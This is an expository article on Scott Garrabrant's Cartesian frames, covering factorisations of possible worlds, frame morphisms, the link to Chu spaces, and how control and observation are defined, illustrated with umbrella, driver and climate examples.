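# Cartesian frames: modelling agents without assuming given variables

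## Agents, variables and sets of possible worlds

A Cartesian frame describes an agent mathematically in terms of its options. It consists of a set of ways the agent can choose to be, a set of ways its environment can be, and a function that maps each pair of these to one way for the whole world to turn out. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, introduced the idea in October 2020. He wanted a theory of agency with fewer starting assumptions than the usual ones. A modeller using frames does not have to specify in advance which variables describe the world, which events are the agent's inputs and outputs, or in what order things happen. The full theory borrows from category theory, a branch of abstract algebra, but its basic notions need only small finite sets.

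### The input-output agent

Much formal work on artificial agents starts with an agent and an environment that exchange signals. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this the cybernetic agent model and defines it as a series of numbered cycles. In cycle k, the agent follows a rule, called its policy, to choose an action yₖ based on the history y₁x₁ … yₖ₋₁xₖ₋₁ of earlier actions and perceptions. The environment then returns a perception xₖ, which depends, deterministically or probabilistically, on that history and the new action. Hutter represents both the agent and the environment as Turing machines, which are idealised computers. They share two tapes, one for signals in each direction, and each has a private work tape. He splits each perception into an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent's task is to maximise the total reward.

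A person who looks out of the window and then decides whether to take an umbrella fits this model well enough. The weather is a perception in one cycle, and the choice about the umbrella is an action in the next. But before the first cycle starts, the modeller has already fixed the possible actions, the possible perceptions, the clock, and the line between the person and everything else. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration built on Hutter's theory, the agent also has every action available in every state. The same work calls the model implicitly dualistic, because a real agent is inside its environment.

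Garrabrant opens *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) with two complaints about models of this kind. The first is that they treat agent and environment as primitives, joined by a simple and stable relation of input to output. When someone speaks, for example, the output could be the movement of the mouth or the words. We have to choose one before we can use the model, and it is hard to see what would make either choice the right one.

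His other complaint is that the modeller fixes one set of variables for describing the world and then cannot switch to a different set, or to a coarser or finer description. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom. She may base all her later reasoning on the wrong variables, and a method of inference that takes the variables as fixed gives her no way to reconsider them.

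The complaint about the line between agent and environment goes back to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy is a robot who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no function that gives her the result of each possible action, since her action is just another fact about the world and only one action ever happens. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She can reason about herself and alter herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. The world may even contain a second robot with the same program and the same past, in which case whether she controls one robot or two depends on where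 one draws the boundary around "Emmy". Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded, and real agents are embedded.

"Embedded Agency" is an informal survey of open problems, and it does not refute Hutter's model. Demski and Garrabrant say they feel they understand Alexei because of that model, and they want to understand Emmy in the same way. Garrabrant grants in the 2020 post that the dualistic picture is often useful. Cartesian frames still divide agent from environment, but the division is one of many that a modeller can apply to the same world. The modeller then works out inputs, outputs and time from that division.

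Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, have since made both points. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices that an observer makes beforehand. One choice is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. If a learning program passes its observations through a neural network, the observer can count the whole network and the random number generator as part of the agent, or only the network's last few layers. Quantities such as the optimal policy can change with this choice, a result they take from earlier work by Nan Jiang. Another choice is the set of causal variables, since the same system can count as an agent under one set but not under another. Their "reference frame", which has no formal definition yet, consists of four such commitments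 and is different from a Cartesian frame.

Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, and here I think their examples fall short of the claim.

Several boundaries are plausible, but some may be better than others, and the paper leaves open which principles we might use to choose among them. Garrabrant's complaint holds as long as more than one boundary is defensible and a theory of agency should let us compare them.

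### Worlds, questions and factorisations

If neither the line nor the variables come first, something else must. Garrabrant starts from a set of possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things could turn out, at a chosen level of detail, and W stands for the set of them all. His own first example has a person who either carries an umbrella (u) or carries none (n), on a day with either rain (r) or sun (s). That makes four worlds:

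W = {ur, us, nr, ns}

In the world ur the person has an umbrella and it rains, and in ns the person has no umbrella and the sun shines. The other worlds are read the same way. The worlds in W don't specify the umbrella's colour, so a modeller who cares about it needs a larger set. A world may be either a snapshot of one moment or the record of a long process.

A partition of W is a division of it into non-empty parts that do not overlap and together cover the whole. Here are two:

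- Umbrella: {ur, us} and {nr, ns}
- Rain: {ur, nr} and {us, ns}

In the talk *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant imagines that someone picks a world and hides it from you. Any question about it that has exactly one answer in each world defines a partition, which groups worlds by their answers. Conversely, every partition corresponds to the question "which part is the hidden world in?" A variable, in the sense used here, is therefore a partition. Statisticians more often define a variable as a function from worlds to values, say 1 for rain and 0 for sun. The partition keeps the distinctions the function draws but drops the names of the values, so "is it raining?" and "is it sunny?" count as the same variable.

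A set of four worlds has fifteen partitions. One puts all the worlds in a single part, so answering the corresponding question gives you no information; Garrabrant calls this partition trivial. Another, which corresponds to the question "which world is it?", puts each world in its own part. The remaining partitions include the variables "is the person getting wet?", which separates nr from the other three worlds, and "does the umbrella match the weather?", which groups ur with ns and us with nr.

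A factorisation of W is a set of variables whose values together determine the world and can occur in every combination. Formally, it is a set of non-trivial partitions of W such that, for each way of choosing one part from every partition, exactly one world lies in all the chosen parts. Equivalently, the function that sends each world to the parts containing it is a bijection from W to the set of all such choices.

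Umbrella and rain pass this test. There are four ways to choose one part from each:

- {ur, us} and {ur, nr} have only ur in common
- {ur, us} and {us, ns} have only us in common
- {nr, ns} and {ur, nr} have only nr in common
- {nr, ns} and {us, ns} have only ns in common

Rain and "getting wet" fail this condition in both possible ways. There is no world in which it is sunny and the person gets wet, and there are two, us and ns, in which it is sunny and the person stays dry. Adding more questions does not help in general. Umbrella, rain and match allow eight lists of answers for only four worlds, and a list such as "umbrella, rain, no match" contradicts itself.

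The definition does not involve probability. Even if people carry umbrellas far more often when it rains, the two questions still factorise W, because all four combinations remain possible.

### Why the worlds do not name their variables

We chose the letters in the worlds' names as labels, so they don't establish that W consists of rain and umbrellas. The table gives the answers to three questions for each world.

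| World | Umbrella? | Rain? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ur | yes | yes | yes |
| us | yes | no | no |
| nr | no | yes | no |
| ns | no | no | yes |

Any two of the three columns identify the world. For example, if you know that the person has an umbrella and that this does not match the weather, you know that the sun is shining. Match is a function of umbrella and rain, and rain is equally a function of umbrella and match. W therefore has three factorisations into two yes-or-no variables, plus a fourth consisting of the single question "which world?". Garrabrant lists the same four for the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, where the variables have no suggestive names.

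Swapping the labels nr and ns leaves the set W and the umbrella partition unchanged, but it turns the rain partition into the match partition. Nothing about the set alone distinguishes these two variables, so nothing about it could make rain the real variable and match the derived one.

Rain seems more basic than a match between umbrella and weather, because clouds produce rain and nothing in the sky produces a match. But this is knowledge about clouds, and it comes from outside W. Garrabrant makes a similar observation about the person's choices. Once she can see the weather, we could describe her basic options as carrying the umbrella or not, or as matching the weather or not. His framework is deliberately neutral between the two descriptions.

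The number of factorisations can grow quickly as worlds are added. A set of eight worlds, enough for three independent yes-or-no questions, has 1,681. But some sets have only a trivial factorisation. In a variant of the umbrella story, Garrabrant adds a fifth world in which a meteor strikes before the person is born. The numbers of answers to the questions in a factorisation must multiply to the number of worlds, and five is prime, so the enlarged set has only the factorisation consisting of the single question "which world?". This is a limitation of the notion, because questions that make sense only in some worlds, like the one about the umbrella here, are common in ordinary life, and a bare list of such worlds may not split into independent variables.

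The aim of deriving variables is to start with a set of possible worlds and no preferred questions about them, then use further structure, such as what an agent can bring about or how probable the worlds are, to work out which questions should count as variables. The choice of variables is then a result that one can examine and revise, rather than an assumption that every later step depends on.

### From forum posts to papers

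Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agents*, the first instalment of the series behind their survey, on 29 October 2018. Between 22 October and 11 November 2020, Garrabrant published twelve posts on Cartesian frames on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two online forums where much of this research first appears. The posts start with the basic definition, then cover ways of combining agents, coarser descriptions of the world, agents within agents and, finally, time.

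The slides for Garrabrant's talk on 25 October 2020 list three conceptual sources: Hutter's agent model, game theory, and Judea Pearl's work on causality, which showed how to infer causal order among given variables. In the first post, Garrabrant describes the project as applying Pearl's style of reasoning to objects like those of game theory, for a purpose like Hutter's. Mathematicians already knew Cartesian frames as Chu spaces. Garrabrant renamed them because he reads them as descriptions of agency and asks different questions about them.

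Two papers appeared in September 2021. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents the framework as a calculus of the actions open to an agent, intended for use in decision theory and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief). Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild rewrote the material for philosophers, according to Garrabrant's announcement of 24 September 2021. The other paper, on finite factored sets, is the source of the definition of factorisation above. It directly addresses how to derive the variables, which was mostly a stated ambition in the 2020 posts, and its basic definitions contain no agent.

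## How a Cartesian frame represents an agent and its environment

A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is a set of agent options, E is a set of environment options, and · is a function from A × E to W. If the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e, the resulting world is a·e.

When A and E are finite, we can write the frame as a matrix. It has a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option, and a world in each cell. For the person with the umbrella, let A = {u, n}, for carrying an umbrella or none, and let E = {r, s}, for rain or sun:

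| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

The person chooses a row, the weather fixes the column, and the cell where the row and column meet is the world. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes the elements of A as ways the agent can choose to be, and he avoids calling them actions or outputs. An option can be a single movement or a rule for behaving over a long period. *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or betrays the other. Cooperating might mean pushing a button every day for five years, and a frame can treat all five years of button-pushing as one row.

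The columns need similar care. A column gives one world for each row, so it amounts to a function from the agent's options to worlds. Garrabrant suggests reading E as the agent's uncertainty about which such function is the true one. Suppose the person half believes that it rains exactly when she leaves her umbrella at home. We can add a column p for this pessimistic possibility:

| | r | s | p |
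|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | us |
| **n** | nr | ns | nr |

If she carries the umbrella and the sun shines, the world is *us*. Columns *s* and *p* both give this world, but they differ in whether it would have rained had she gone without the umbrella. An environment option can therefore include facts about what would have happened that cannot be determined from the resulting world.

### What the definition leaves out and what it assumes

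A Cartesian frame does not represent time, so it does not specify whether the agent chooses before or after the environment. Instead of inputs and outputs, the modeller uses observation and control, which depend only on the pattern of worlds in the frame's matrix.

A Cartesian frame also has no utilities or probabilities. The umbrella matrix doesn't show whether the person minds getting wet, how likely rain is, or which row she will choose. In a comment below his last post, Garrabrant suggests that someone might later add an account of what agents should do.

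The definition assumes that the agent can freely choose any row. It also assumes that every row is compatible with every column, because the function must return a world for each pair. The modeller sometimes has to redefine a row to meet this requirement. If a thief has taken the umbrella in one of the possible environments, the person cannot carry it there, so the modeller has to replace the row "carry the umbrella" with "carry the umbrella if it is there". The cell in the thief's column is then a world in which the person has no umbrella.

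If the laws of physics fix what the person does, only one row ever occurs, so one may doubt that anyone has such freedom. Garrabrant presents a frame as a first-person perspective added to a third-person set of worlds, not as a description of a deterministic system from outside. It shows how things look from the position of something we have decided to model as choosing. This leaves part of the problem about Emmy, the embedded robot, unsolved. She has no function from her possible actions to their results. A frame contains such a function, but the modeller supplies it, and the theory does not explain how Emmy could come to have it herself.

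The other assumption is the set W. Garrabrant says in *Time in Cartesian Frames* that W fits badly with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. For example, a person may be unsure about the billionth digit of π, although only one digit is possible. A set with one world for each candidate digit would include nine impossible worlds, and the person could not tell which nine. Garrabrant calls extending frames to handle logical uncertainty a major open problem.

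### Decision matrices and games

Tables with options down the side are much older than Cartesian frames. *Cartesian Frames* relates frames to the decision matrices of Leonard Savage, a statistician who published an influential theory of rational choice in 1954. In Savage's matrix, the rows are acts, the columns are states of the world, and the cells are consequences, such as "dry, but with an umbrella to carry around". Savage also worked with limited descriptions of a decision, which he called small worlds. The modeller limits the set W in the same way by choosing how much detail to include.

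Savage's states describe everything relevant except what the person does. A frame's worlds are the entries in its matrix, so they can also describe what the agent does. Savage uses the person's preferences among acts to derive a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence, whereas a frame includes no probabilities or utilities. Savage also defines an act as a function from states to consequences, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act. A frame may have two different options with identical rows.

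A frame looks even more like a game in normal form, which is a table with one player's strategies as rows, the other's as columns, and a pair of payoffs in each cell. We can turn a frame into such a game by choosing two utility functions on worlds, U_A for the agent and U_E for the environment, and replacing each world a·e with the pair (U_A(a·e), U_E(a·e)). Garrabrant admits that giving the environment a utility function is a bit odd.

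He uses the ultimatum game to show what the table hides. A proposer divides twelve coins by offering the responder either six or three, and the responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. In the table the responder chooses the row and the proposer the column, with the proposer's payoff first:

| | Offer 6 | Offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept 6, accept 3** | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
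| **Accept 6, reject 3** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Reject 6, accept 3** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Reject 6, reject 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists can also draw this game as a tree, called its extensive form, which shows that the proposer moves first and that the responder knows the offer before answering. The table doesn't show the order of moves explicitly, and it represents the responder's knowledge only by making each row a policy with an answer for each offer. Without its labels, the table would show only which pairs of strategies lead to the same result. Garrabrant describes much of his project as trying to work back from this pattern to the tree.

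The comparison with games also brings out a symmetry. Neither player in a normal-form game has a special status, and the definition of a frame likewise imposes the same conditions on A and E. Every frame therefore has a dual, written C*, which swaps the two sets and turns the matrix on its side. The dual of the umbrella frame is:

| | u | n |
|---|---|---|
| **r** | ur | nr |
| **s** | us | ns |

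Here the weather is in the agent's position and the person is part of its environment. Taking the dual twice gives back the original frame, so each definition or theorem about agents has a counterpart about environments, though the counterpart does not always make sense in everyday terms.

### When two frames count as the same

Suppose the person can also carry the umbrella while humming. The worlds in W do not specify whether the person hums, so the new row contains ur and us, like row u. The two rows are duplicates, meaning that they contain the same world in every column. Columns can also be duplicates. If we split rain into rain from the west and rain from the east, and the worlds in W do not specify the direction, both new columns contain ur and nr. Whether two options are duplicates depends on W, since a more detailed set of worlds could specify humming or the direction of the rain.

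To remove this redundancy, we keep one row from each group of duplicate rows and one column from each group of duplicate columns. The result is the biextensional collapse of the frame. We can start with either the rows or the columns. Two columns that agree on one copy of a row agree on every other copy, so deleting the extra copies doesn't change which columns are duplicates.

Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are the same apart from the names of the rows and columns. For example, the umbrella frame with humming is equivalent to the one without. In *Biextensional Equivalence* (2020), Garrabrant says he wants to classify frames by how their agents and environments affect possible worlds, and this relation depends on nothing else. It suits a theory that starts from worlds, because such a theory doesn't need to distinguish two options if choosing between them never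 changes which world results.

### Morphisms and the driver's roads

We often want to compare frames that are not equivalent, such as those of a stronger and a weaker agent in similar circumstances. For this the theory uses morphisms. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same W. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E. The glossary *Cartesian Frames Definitions* gives the condition that they must satisfy for every a in A and every f in F:

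a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f

Each side of the equation combines an option a of C's agent with an option f of D's environment. On the left, we use h to translate f into an option of C's environment, then combine it with a. On the right, we use g to translate a into an option of D's agent, then combine it with f. The pair (g, h) is a morphism if both sides give the same world for every a and f.

*Cartesian Frames* introduces the idea with a driver who can choose between two roads and later among three. We can fill in the roads and the traffic ourselves. Say the driver can take the main road, which is fast unless there is a jam, or the coast road, which always makes her late. The worlds record which road she takes and whether she is on time. This is the frame C:

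| | clear | jammed |
|---|---|---|
| **main** | main, on time | main, late |
| **coast** | coast, late | coast, late |

Now she learns of a tunnel, which is fast when it is open and causes a long detour when it is shut. A complete environment option must now specify the state of the tunnel as well, so the frame D has four columns:

| | clear, open | clear, shut | jammed, open | jammed, shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
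| **main** | main, on time | main, on time | main, late | main, late |
| **coast** | coast, late | coast, late | coast, late | coast, late |
| **tunnel** | tunnel, on time | tunnel, late | tunnel, on time | tunnel, late |

For the morphism from C to D, let g send main to main and coast to coast, and let h drop the tunnel's state, so that (jammed, open) and (jammed, shut) both go to jammed. The equation has to hold in eight cases, one for each pairing of the two agent options with the four environment options. For the main road and the environment (jammed, open), the left side is main·jammed, because h gives jammed, and the right side is main⋆(jammed, open), because g leaves main as it is. Both are the world "main, late". The other seven cases work in the same way.

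The example also shows why h runs backward. We can get the environment of C from the environment of D by ignoring the tunnel, but we can't go the other way, because "jammed" alone does not determine whether the tunnel is open.

There is no morphism from D to C, because taking the tunnel in D always results in a tunnel world, and no cell of C contains one. So having a morphism from C to D but not from D to C fits the intuition that D's driver is better off. But a morphism can also point to an agent whose environment has fewer options. For example, a traffic report that rules out a jam gives the driver no new road, but it means less can go wrong. We can represent this by deleting the column "jammed" from C, and there is a morphism from C to the smaller frame but none back.

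Morphisms also allow a second definition of equivalence, which doesn't require deleting rows or columns. Two frames are equivalent if there are morphisms in both directions such that applying one and then the other, in either order, takes each row and each column to itself or a duplicate. Garrabrant calls this homotopy equivalence, and it gives the same result as comparing the frames' collapses. When g and h are both one-to-one correspondences, the morphism is an isomorphism, and the two frames differ only in the names of their options. It may be hard to determine whether a morphism exists between two frames. Garrabrant asks whether this problem is NP-complete, which would make a fast general method unlikely.

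### Chu spaces under another name

A Cartesian frame is a Chu space, a structure that Michael Barr and his student Po-Hsiang Chu introduced in 1979 for purposes unrelated to agency. A Chu space over a set K consists of a set of points, a set of states, and a function that maps each pair of a point and a state to an element of K. In a Cartesian frame, the points are the agent's options, the states are the environment's options, and K is the set of possible worlds. Cartesian frames also have the same morphisms as Chu spaces.

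The most commonly studied Chu spaces have only 0s and 1s in their cells. *Chu Spaces* (Pratt, 1999) uses such matrices to represent many familiar structures, including partially ordered sets and topological spaces. For a topological space, the rows are its points and the columns its open sets, and a cell contains 1 if the point lies in the open set. A continuous function from one space to another sends points of the first to points of the second. It also sends each open set U of the second space back to the set of points that land in U, which continuity requires to be open. The equation for morphisms then means that a point lands in U exactly when it belongs to the set that U is sent back to. The backward map on environments is a version of this map on open sets.

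Garrabrant could therefore reuse much existing mathematics, including the dual and several ways of combining frames. Because he reads the rows as options, it is natural to ask, for instance, whether some row stays entirely within a given set of worlds, which would mean the agent can guarantee an outcome. A topologist has less reason to ask this about points and open sets. Garrabrant writes in *Time in Cartesian Frames* that someone more proficient in category theory could rebuild the whole framework and greatly improve it.

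Any function of two arguments is a Cartesian frame, so we learn nothing about whether a system is an agent from being able to write down a frame for it.

### Are A and E two given variables?

Cartesian frames are supposed to do without given variables, but the modeller begins by splitting the choices into A and E, each of which looks like a variable. If both are variables, Garrabrant has only replaced a long list of given variables with two.

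For the umbrella frame this is a fair description. Each of the four pairs leads to its own world, so "which row?" has exactly one answer in each world, and so does "which column?". These two questions are the variables umbrella and rain, and together they factorise W. We can build another frame over the same worlds, in which the person decides whether her umbrella will match the weather:

| | r | s |
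|---|---|---|
| **match** | ur | ns |
| **mismatch** | nr | us |

The variables are now match and rain. Preferring one of these two frames to the other means preferring one factorisation of W.

Garrabrant describes frames this way in a later post, *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), where a frame expresses the set of world states, S, as a product S = A × E. Andrew Critch, whose work on the boundaries of agents prompted the post, suggested in reply that "Cartesian factorisations" would be a better name. Garrabrant kept the old name because he saw little benefit in changing it.

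But the definition of 2020 is more general than the equation S = A × E. It does not require the function from pairs to worlds to be one-to-one, and when two pairs lead to the same world, we may be unable to recover the choices from that world. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, gives an example about the climate. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the environment "chooses" whether the ice sheets melt. If both happen the world is Hot, if exactly one happens it is Neutral, and otherwise it is Cool:

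| | ice melts | ice stays |
|---|---|---|
| **traps sunlight** | Hot | Neutral |
| **does not trap it** | Neutral | Cool |

Shah picked the atmosphere because nobody would naturally treat it as an agent, so the reader has to follow the rule rather than rely on intuitions about choosing. Two different pairs of agent and environment options lead to Neutral, so in that world the question "did the atmosphere trap sunlight?" has no answer, and neither does the question about the ice. Neither is therefore a variable on W = {Hot, Neutral, Cool}. W has three elements, and three is prime, so W cannot be factorised into two non-trivial variables, but the frame still exists.

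The meteor story works similarly. Its five worlds have only the trivial factorisation, but a frame for them needs just one more column, m, with the meteor world in both of its cells:

| | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | m |
| **n** | nr | ns | m |

A defender of the objection can reply that W is too coarse in these examples. If the worlds also recorded the sunlight and the ice, there would be four climates, one for each pair. Perhaps a description of the world in full physical detail would always distinguish the pairs, but the modeller can use a frame without one. She would need something like it to treat A and E as variables of the world.

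The objection still partly holds. The modeller still has to provide A and E, and these sets factorise the set of pairs A × E even where they do not factorise W. She also has to assume that every agent option is compatible with every environment option. *Boundaries vs Frames* gives a case where this assumption fails. Suppose a state of the world assigns a number to each point of a plane, and that these numbers vary continuously. The agent is a region of the plane, including its edge, and the environment is everything outside the region, plus the same edge. The two sides must assign the same numbers along the edge, so a state of one side is not compatible with every state of the other, and S is no longer A × E.

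Garrabrant solves this by first fixing the state of the edge. For each edge state f, every inside state that agrees with f can be combined with every outside state that agrees with f. S is then a collection of smaller products, one for each f. The agent and environment are therefore independent only given the state of the edge. An ordinary Cartesian frame has no place for such a condition, so a modeller who uses one assumes that the agent and environment are independent without it.

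### Partitions into rectangles

Umbrella frames and the climate frame differ in another way, which Garrabrant raises among the ideas for future work below his last post. He calls a frame a partition into rectangles if it satisfies this condition for all options:

if a₀·e₀ = a₁·e₁, then a₀·e₀ = a₀·e₁

In words, if two cells contain the same world, then so does the cell in the row of the first and the column of the second. Swapping the two cells shows that the remaining corner contains it too. The cells containing a world w are therefore all the combinations of some set of rows with some set of columns. If we reordered the rows and columns to place those rows together and those columns together, these cells would form a solid block.

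The 2×2 umbrella frame satisfies the condition because each world occupies a block of one cell. The condition still holds when the meteor is added, since the world m fills a block two rows high and one column wide. The pessimist's frame also satisfies it, with the world us occupying row u in columns s and p. The climate frame does not, because Neutral lies in two opposite corners and the other two corners, which would also have to be Neutral, are Hot and Cool. The climate frame has no duplicates that could explain this, and adding or removing duplicates never affects whether a frame satisfies the condition.

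In a partition into rectangles, once someone knows the world, anything else she could learn about the agent's option is independent of anything else she could learn about the environment's. In the meteor world, she does not know whether the person would have taken an umbrella, but if she found out, she would learn nothing more about the environment. In the Neutral world, by contrast, if she finds out that the atmosphere trapped sunlight, she can conclude that the ice stayed.

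Garrabrant explains that in such a frame the description of the world is fine enough to fit the division into A and E. He singles these frames out because he thinks there may be much more to say about them than about frames in general, but he proves nothing about them there. Even these frames do not always make A and E variables of the world. The meteor frame is a partition into rectangles, but its world m contains no information about the umbrella.

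## How control and observation are read off a frame

Garrabrant replaces an agent's outputs with controllables and its inputs with observables, both of which are sets of possible worlds. Each set corresponds to a property of the world. For example, {ur, nr} corresponds to the property that it rains. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses the example of the set of worlds in which woolly mammoths exist. Controlling this set means controlling whether there are mammoths.

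### What an agent can guarantee

Let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame over W, and let S be a set of worlds in W. The agent can ensure S if it has an option that leads to a world in S whatever the environment does. It can prevent S if it has an option that leads to a world outside S whatever the environment does. It controls S if it can do both:

- Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : for some a in A, a·e ∈ S for every e in E}
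- Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : for some a in A, a·e ∉ S for every e in E}
- Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C)

A set of worlds S is ensurable if some row of the matrix lies entirely inside S, and preventable if some row lies entirely outside it. In the two-row umbrella frame, the person has to decide in a room without a window. Row u makes {ur, us} ensurable, and row n makes {nr, ns} ensurable. Each set contains exactly the worlds the other leaves out, so she can also prevent either one. She therefore controls whether she has an umbrella.

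She can also ensure anything that follows from having one, such as staying dry, which is the set {ur, us, ns}. But she doesn't control whether she stays dry, because she can't ensure that she gets wet. If the sun shines, she is dry with or without the umbrella. The slides for Garrabrant's talk, *Cartesian Frames*, list seven ensurable sets for this frame: the two rows, the four sets of three worlds, and W itself. Only the two rows are controllable.

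These definitions make precise the idea that a morphism goes from a weaker agent to a stronger one. Suppose (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, and row a of C lies inside S. Every world in row g(a) of D also appears in row a, because g(a)⋆f = a·h(f), so row g(a) lies inside S too. D's agent can therefore ensure everything that C's agent can. Garrabrant (2020) points out in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that D's agent can also control everything that C's agent can.

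Control behaves less regularly when we combine agents. Garrabrant originally claimed in that post that an agent who can choose between the options of two others controls only what at least one of them controls. Ramana Kumar refuted this in a comment with an example of two agents and two possible worlds, x and y. One agent can guarantee x but not y, and the other can guarantee y but not x, so neither controls anything. An agent with the options of both can guarantee either world, so it controls which one results. Garrabrant deleted the claim and explained that early versions of the theory had only ensurable sets.

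### What an agent can respond to

To observe whether it is raining, in Garrabrant's sense, is to be able to do one thing if it rains and another if it doesn't, for any two things one could do. Given a set S and two options a₀ and a₁, he writes if(S, a₀, a₁) for the set of all options a that meet two conditions for every e in E:

- if a·e ∈ S, then a·e = a₀·e
- if a·e ∉ S, then a·e = a₁·e

Such an option copies a₀ in the worlds in S and a₁ in all others. It carries out the conditional policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁". The set S is observable if the agent has an option for every policy of this form:

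Obs(C) = {S ⊆ W : for all a₀, a₁ in A, if(S, a₀, a₁) is not empty}

The person without a window cannot observe rain, because the policy "if it rains, do u; otherwise, do n" needs a row with ur in column r and ns in column s, and her matrix has none. Her only observable sets are W, which contains every world, and the empty set. Both are trivial, because a policy conditioned on either one reduces to a₀ or a₁.

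Now give her a window. She can still take the umbrella or leave it regardless of the weather, but she can also take it if and only if it rains (u↔r), or if and only if the sun shines (u↔s):

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |
| **u↔r** | ur | ns |
| **u↔s** | nr | us |

For any two of these rows, there is a row that agrees with one of them in the rain and with the other in the sun. So {ur, nr} and {us, ns} are now observable, along with W and the empty set. The controllable sets are the other four two-world sets, one for each row. She could already control whether she has an umbrella, and the window lets her also control whether she has it exactly when it rains.

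If an agent can observe S and T, it can also observe their complements, their union and their intersection. For the union, for example, it nests one conditional policy inside another: "if S, do a₀; otherwise, if T, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁". So when W is finite, the observable sets are exactly the unions of parts of a single partition. This means a single variable describes what the agent can observe, and for the person at the window that variable is rain.

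The set W alone doesn't distinguish rain from match, but this frame does, though it still doesn't distinguish umbrella from match. If we swap the worlds us and ns throughout the table, we get the same four rows in a different order. Rain is still the observable variable, but the umbrella partition has become the match partition. This symmetry makes precise Garrabrant's neutrality about which of the agent's options are basic. The frame distinguishes rain only because the modeller has already supplied the rows and columns.

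### A meteor that strikes before the agent's birth

The person at the window has a different set of controllables if a meteor might strike before she is born. We add a column m, and every cell in it contains the meteor world:

| | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | m |
| **n** | nr | ns | m |
| **u↔r** | ur | ns | m |
| **u↔s** | nr | us | m |

Every row contains m, so every ensurable set contains m and every preventable set lacks it. No set can be both ensurable and preventable, so she controls nothing, not even whether she has an umbrella. She can still ensure {ur, us, m}, the property that she has an umbrella if no meteor strikes.

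Garrabrant finds it counter-intuitive that an agent should have no outputs just because it might never have existed, and he offers two ways around this. We could treat the ensurable sets as the agent's outputs, with or without the preventable ones, or we could ask what the agent controls assuming that no meteor strikes. The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* defines this kind of assumption as an operation on frames. To assume that the environment's option lies in a subset F of E, we keep all the rows and delete every column outside F. Deleting column m restores the earlier frame and its four controllable sets.

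Her observable sets are the eight possible unions of {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and {m}. So she counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, which is also odd, because she never exists in the world where it does. For example, the option a₁ already implements the policy "if the meteor strikes, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁", because in column m it leads to m, just as a₀ would, and in the other columns the policy requires a₁. The condition for observability holds vacuously because none of her options makes any difference once the meteor has struck.

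Observing a property in this sense means having an option for every policy that depends on the property. The agent does not need to perceive the property.

### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

Having more options does not always let an agent observe more, because some conditional policies are impossible for any agent. In the pessimist's frame, column p has the world us in row u and the world nr in row n. Suppose we try to let her see the weather before she chooses, by adding the row "umbrella if and only if it rains". No world can fill that row's entry in column p, because the weather there depends on her choice. If it rains, she takes the umbrella, but in column p taking it means the sun shines. If the sun shines, she leaves the umbrella at home, but then it rains.

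Garrabrant generalises this in a lemma: if S is observable, then each column lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

For the proof, suppose S is observable but some column e contains worlds both inside and outside S. Let a₀ be an option for which a₀·e is outside S, and a₁ an option for which a₁·e is inside S. Since S is observable, the agent has an option a that matches a₀ when the resulting world is in S and a₁ when it is not. If the world a·e is inside S, it equals a₀·e, which is outside S. If it is outside S, it equals a₁·e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such column. Rohin Shah compares the contradiction to "this sentence is false".

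It follows that no set is both controllable and observable, as long as the environment has at least one option. If the agent controls S, one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so it contains a world inside S and a world outside S. By the lemma, S is not observable. In the umbrella example, if someone could both control and observe whether she carries an umbrella, she could adopt the policy of carrying it exactly when she isn't carrying it, which is impossible.

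The proof needs at least one column. In a frame with a row but no columns, every set is controllable and observable, because there are no cells that could violate either condition.

A similar argument covers properties the agent can ensure but not prevent. If S is ensurable, some row lies entirely in S, so every column contains at least one world in S. If S is also observable, then by the lemma every column lies entirely in S, so S contains every world in the matrix. An agent can therefore both ensure and observe a property only if the property is inevitable.

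The lemma gives a necessary condition for observability, but not a sufficient one. In the room without a window, column r lies entirely inside {ur, nr} and column s entirely outside it, so the environment alone determines whether it rains. Rain is still not observable, because two of the four rows the agent would need are missing.

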